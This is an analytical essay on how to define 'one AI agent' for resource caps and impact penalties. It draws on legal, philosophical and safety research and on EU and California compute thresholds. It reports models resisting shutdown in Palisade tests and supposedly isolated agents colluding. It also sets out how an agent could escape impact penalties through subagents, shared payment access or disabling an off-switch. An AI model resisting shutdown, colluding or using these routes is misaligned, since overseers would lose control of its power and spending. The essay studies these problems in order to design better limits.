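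Under a cap per line of descent, each child's allowance can come out of its parent's. The original might give 20 units to each copy and 10 to the script, and keep 30. The total then stays at 100 over any number of generations. But the rule covers only what the agent starts, so it doesn't cover the contractor the agent hired or any existing program the agent pays or persuades to help. If another clinic adopts the script for its own purposes, its use still counts against the first clinic's agent. Someone also has to decide where the line begins. If it begins with the supplier's program that launches every clinic's assistant, all the clinics share one allowance again.

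A cap per beneficiary covers the contractor, but it also covers the clinic's payroll software, which has nothing to do with the agent. And it misses a copy that no longer serves the clinic. If the copy uses its 50 units on its own project, no customer benefits, so the use doesn't count towards any customer's cap. A designer would probably want the limit most in that case.

### What counts as one AI

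The cap would be easier to write if AI systems came in natural units. Lawyers face the same problem when they want to know which AI caused some harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines an AI agent asked to speed up a home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself and enlists models from other companies, and months later the FBI arrives because one of them has used a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies might count as one agent, as eighteen, or as part of a single agent that also includes the other companies' models.

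Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from thick identification, which sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals. A resource cap per beneficiary needs something like thin identification, while a cap on "the agent" seems to need thick identification.

The simplest candidate for what counts as one agent is a set of trained weights, which a supplier can easily count. Jan Kulveit, in *The Pando Problem* (2025), thinks this is probably the most common conception in AI safety, where people ask whether a model could copy itself out of a laboratory. Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that share one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, so each tree is in a way an individual, but the grove is also one organism. Similarly,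 one set of weights can support both a helpful character and a sneaky one, and developers could probably recreate a character fairly well by training a different model on enough of its output. On that account, two agents could share the same weights, and one agent could move to different weights.

The running instance is no better if it means a particular piece of hardware, since one conversation can move among chips in several data centres. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains David Chalmers's answer with the example of an online shopping cart, which is one virtual object that a customer can fill and return to, even though many machines around the world may store and display it.

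In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that we talk to virtual entities bound to conversation-based threads of memory. He calls them quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and denies that they are models in the abstract or instances on hardware. This fits how people use chatbots, because what the user said earlier shapes the next reply. But a cap per conversation would allow the clinic's assistant 3,000 units in a 30-day month if it started a new conversation each morning. We could say that the notes file joins these conversations into one thread, but then two copies that read the same file might also be on one thread.

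Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like for the one having it. This omission may matter to someone who wants to know who they have been talking to, but it matters much less for a resource cap, because a copy uses the same amount of electricity whether or not it experiences anything.

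Another candidate is the model together with its prompts, memory and tools. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define the identity of such an agent as whichever of its attributes stay nearly the same over a chosen period:

$$
\mathcal{I} = \{\, a_i : d(a_{i,t},\, a_{i,t'}) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t, t' \text{ in the period} \,\}
$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is an attribute at time $t$, such as the agent's description of its role, $d$ measures how far two values differ, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference we are willing to ignore. Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that the result depends on the choice of attributes and period. In their experiments, simulated agents' descriptions of themselves drifted away from the starting prompt during the interactions. That makes the definition useful for testing reliability but risky for a cap. An agent that drifted far enough in a month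 would count as a new agent and get another 100 units, and it could drift just by describing itself differently.

### Copies that act together

The remaining candidate is a whole group of copies. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the two fence. A real fight is hard because one brain plans both hands' moves. Copies of a model might similarly cooperate more easily than they compete, even without exchanging messages, because each can predict the others' behaviour from its own.

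*Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* shows that training can group systems in other ways. Developers could run one model on two parts of a mathematics problem and reward both runs according to the combined result, so that the runs share weights and a reward but no context. They could also have two companies' models take turns in one conversation and train them as a single player, in which case the models would share a context and a reward but no weights.

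Arbel and colleagues think the grouping should follow goals, and give the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose the authorities punish Anna for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will take the blame and pass her property to Betty. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. By the same reasoning, three copies that all want the same refrigerator should share one allowance.

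We can't easily tell which case we are in. Arbel and colleagues point out that two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down, and resisted more when the prompt included a statement that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. This is weak evidence, because the added statement also made the shutdown sound permanent.

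Agents that run separately can still act together. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents presumed to be isolated had communicated and acted jointly. A resource cap on each process would have given each of those agents its own allowance, which they could then have pooled.

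Kulveit advises researchers to check whether a safety conclusion holds under different assumptions about what counts as the individual. A cap on the combined resource use of all programs on one server passes this test because, like a limit on the clinic's total payments, it can be enforced without deciding which programs belong to the agent.

### A company as the unit

Arbel and colleagues propose a unit created by law, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It is a company that identifiable people own and AI systems run, and it can hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every act on its behalf must carry a digital certificate, and the AI manager that holds the certificate can grant narrower permissions to other AI systems.

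They expect A-corps to develop coherent goals on their own. AI systems need computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would own it. A manager would therefore have a strong reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since any other system might waste or steal the A-corp's resources. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. This prediction relies on an analogy with ordinary companies and assumes that AI managers can judge one another's goals better than people can.

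If the cap applied to each A-corp, the original, its copies and the script would all draw on one account, which would also pay the contractor's fee. This improves on all four rules in the table because the cap applies to the holder of the money. But an owner could set up ten A-corps and get 1,000 units, so the law would have to count all of an owner's A-corps together. An act without the certificate also isn't legally the A-corp's. If a copy used somebody else's computers without permission, that use wouldn't appear in the A-corp's accounts.

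### Limiting what an agent could achieve

A designer could also try to limit an agent's abilities directly, without deciding which holdings count. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. Besides its main task, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals, and it loses reward when an action changes how well it could achieve them. These goals needn't be ones anybody cares about. Money and computing power help with most goals, so gaining a lot of either should reduce the agent's reward.

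Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward that the agent could collect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

$$
P(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\, Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \,\big|
$$

and the agent maximises its ordinary reward $R$ minus a scaled version of this:

$$
R - \lambda\, \frac{P}{N}
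$$

The scale $N$ can be the sum of the values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the clinic's assistant has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and $\lambda$ is 0.67, as in most of Turner and colleagues' experiments. Sending a recommendation lowers one of the values to 9, so the penalty is 1. Dividing this by the scale of 20 and multiplying by $\lambda$ gives a loss of about 0.03. Taking control of the clinic's bank account raises both values to 20, so the penalty is 20 and the loss is 0.67. If either action would earn 0.5 for getting a refrigerator bought, only the recommendation is worthwhile.

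The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent about to be shut down could avoid the shutdown and so greatly increase what it can achieve. If only losses counted, the formula would not penalise the agent for this.

The method was tested in five small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a goal without side effects such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. The auxiliary goals were drawn at random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. This suggests that a designer needn't list every side effect in advance, but the result may not hold in larger environments.

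The simplest version of the penalty failed a test with an off-switch, which the agent could disable during the first two steps. An auxiliary goal might give one point for every step the agent stays on, with later points counting slightly less. This goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch immediately and 249 if it waits one step, since it could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with the real alternative, shutdown. Turner and colleagues address this with a rollout, which uses a model of the world to compare the results several steps later.

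*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three other limitations of the penalty: it requires calculating the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and it gives no guarantee about how often violations will occur. The paper's own method replaces the $Q$ values with other scores and adjusts $\lambda$ during use, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Choosing a better $\lambda$ changes the penalty's strength, but it doesn't change whose abilities the penalty measures.

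### Power that the agent has given away

Every $Q_i$ in Turner and colleagues' formula describes what one particular agent could achieve. Stuart Armstrong, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, objects that the formula therefore doesn't count power passed to a subagent outside the agent's control. In his example, a robot in a grid world incurs a penalty if it becomes better able to reach a red button. If it builds a second robot and that robot stands beside the button, the first robot is no closer to the button than before, so it incurs no penalty.

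The result is different if the second robot obeys orders. The first robot could then tell the second to press the button, and the formula counts that as the first robot's ability. So the measure includes a subagent's power only as far as the agent controls it. This is awkward for a safety measure, because a powerful system that nobody controls is more worrying than one that takes orders.

The objection applies mainly to gains in power. Armstrong finds that subagents let an agent become stronger, but not weaker, than the penalty was meant to allow. He therefore thinks subagents undermine relative reachability less, because this earlier method penalises an agent only for losing the ability to reach some situations.

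*In theory*, his more general argument, shows that the penalty for having a subagent can be zero under certain assumptions. He acknowledges that the most debatable part of his case is whether an agent could create the subagent without incurring a penalty. His examples show that this is possible in simple worlds. For complicated ones, he assumes that a very intelligent agent would probably find a way.

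To repair the formula by adding what each subagent could achieve, we would have to say what a subagent is, and Armstrong uses a boulder to show why that is hard. Suppose the agent sets a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn towards the button, because its momentum determines where it goes. Now suppose that a simple robot rolls past instead, programmed only to go straight ahead. Its program determines where it goes just as firmly. If we count what the robot could have done with a different program, it is unclear why we shouldn't count what the boulder could have done with a different push.

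The agent's price-list script raises the same problem. It always downloads the same pages, so it is hard to say what it "could" achieve. But its 30 units appear on the bill whether or not it is a subagent, so a cap on use can include them without deciding whether it is one. The boulder is therefore much less of a problem for limits on measurable use than for limits on ability.

One reply to Armstrong is to base the penalty on later effects instead of on a list of subagents. We use a rollout to compare a future in which the agent acts once and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing throughout. If the act created a subagent, that subagent would keep working in the first future, and the penalty would reflect the difference.

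In *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong answers that this still requires identifying what a subagent is, which he suspects is impossible. He adds that the penalty for creating a subagent has to be larger than the penalties for the agent's other useful options. A capable subagent can control its effects very precisely, so creating one might incur one of the lowest penalties of anything the agent could do.

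The other participant responds that a designer only needs to recognise the starting situation, and can treat any departure from it as a change. I think this answers Armstrong's point about identification, at least when creating a subagent has visible effects during the rollout, but not his point about relative cost. The other participant also concedes that rollouts have a problem. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will crash, so every turn of the wheel that keeps the car on the road makes a large difference and incurs a penalty.

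A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures* suggests that the formula fails because it doesn't distinguish subagents from people. For example, if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, whether his parents are responsible depends on his age and many other factors. People have developed complicated rules for such cases, and the commenter doubts that a short formula can replace them. Another participant replies that responsibility is irrelevant and that simple measures already work in complex environments. Both could be right about different tasks, since limiting one agent's power requires assigning responsibility, while measuring total change doesn't.

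In software, an agent can also give another system power without losing any of its own. Suppose the clinic's assistant can already make payments, and at its request the supplier gives the second copy the same access. The assistant can do exactly what it could before. If the second copy doesn't take orders from it, the one-step penalty for the request may be close to zero, even though two systems can now spend the clinic's money.

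### Laws that stipulate the unit

Legislators have had to choose a unit to regulate without a theory of agents, and the main laws on advanced AI use the model. These laws set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers have extra duties for models above a threshold, but exceeding it isn't forbidden.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose: its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and allows exceptions. For example, a model that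 only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took $10^{24}$ operations. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that if a smaller model is made by distilling or compressing a larger one, the larger model's compute also counts toward the smaller model's total. A developer therefore can't escape the threshold by making a small model from a large one, much as an agent under a cap per line of descent can't get a new allowance by starting a copy.

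California's SB 53 applies to "frontier" models and sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. Under the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), operations used for the original training run count toward the threshold, as do those used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. Suppose a developer uses $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the original run, $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ for fine-tuning and $10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning. The original run alone is below the threshold, but the total of $1.05 \times 10^{26}$ is above it.

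SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. A developer therefore can't avoid these duties by splitting into several companies. An A-corp's owner could use the same tactic unless the law on A-corps contained a similar clause.

Neither compute total includes the computation a model does for its users after training. Suppose each running copy uses $10^{18}$ operations a day. A million copies would use $10^{26}$ in 100 days, which equals California's threshold, without adding anything to the total. Excluding this computation makes sense if the purpose is to identify capable models, because running a model more often doesn't change its weights. But a copy can achieve more if it has longer to work on a problem, and the conclusions of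 a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre include a separate heading on the growth of this "inference compute".

SB 53's definition also doesn't mention distillation or synthetic data, so a developer might argue that a small model trained on a large one's answers is a new model whose training compute is counted from zero. The law covers the risk that a model will evade its developer's control, but Arbel and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how to attribute the evasion when a system consists of millions of instances or creates subagents.

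By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a rule will apply to them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The same criteria would suit the clinic's cap, and limits on accounts meet them better than limits on agents do. The clinic could allow ten processor-hours a month on the supplier's servers and £5,000 a month from its own bank account. Both copies of the model would share the ten hours, whether they were one agent or two, and the contractor's fee would count towards the £5,000. But neither account would record the research if the assistant persuaded fifty suppliers' chatbots to do it for nothing.
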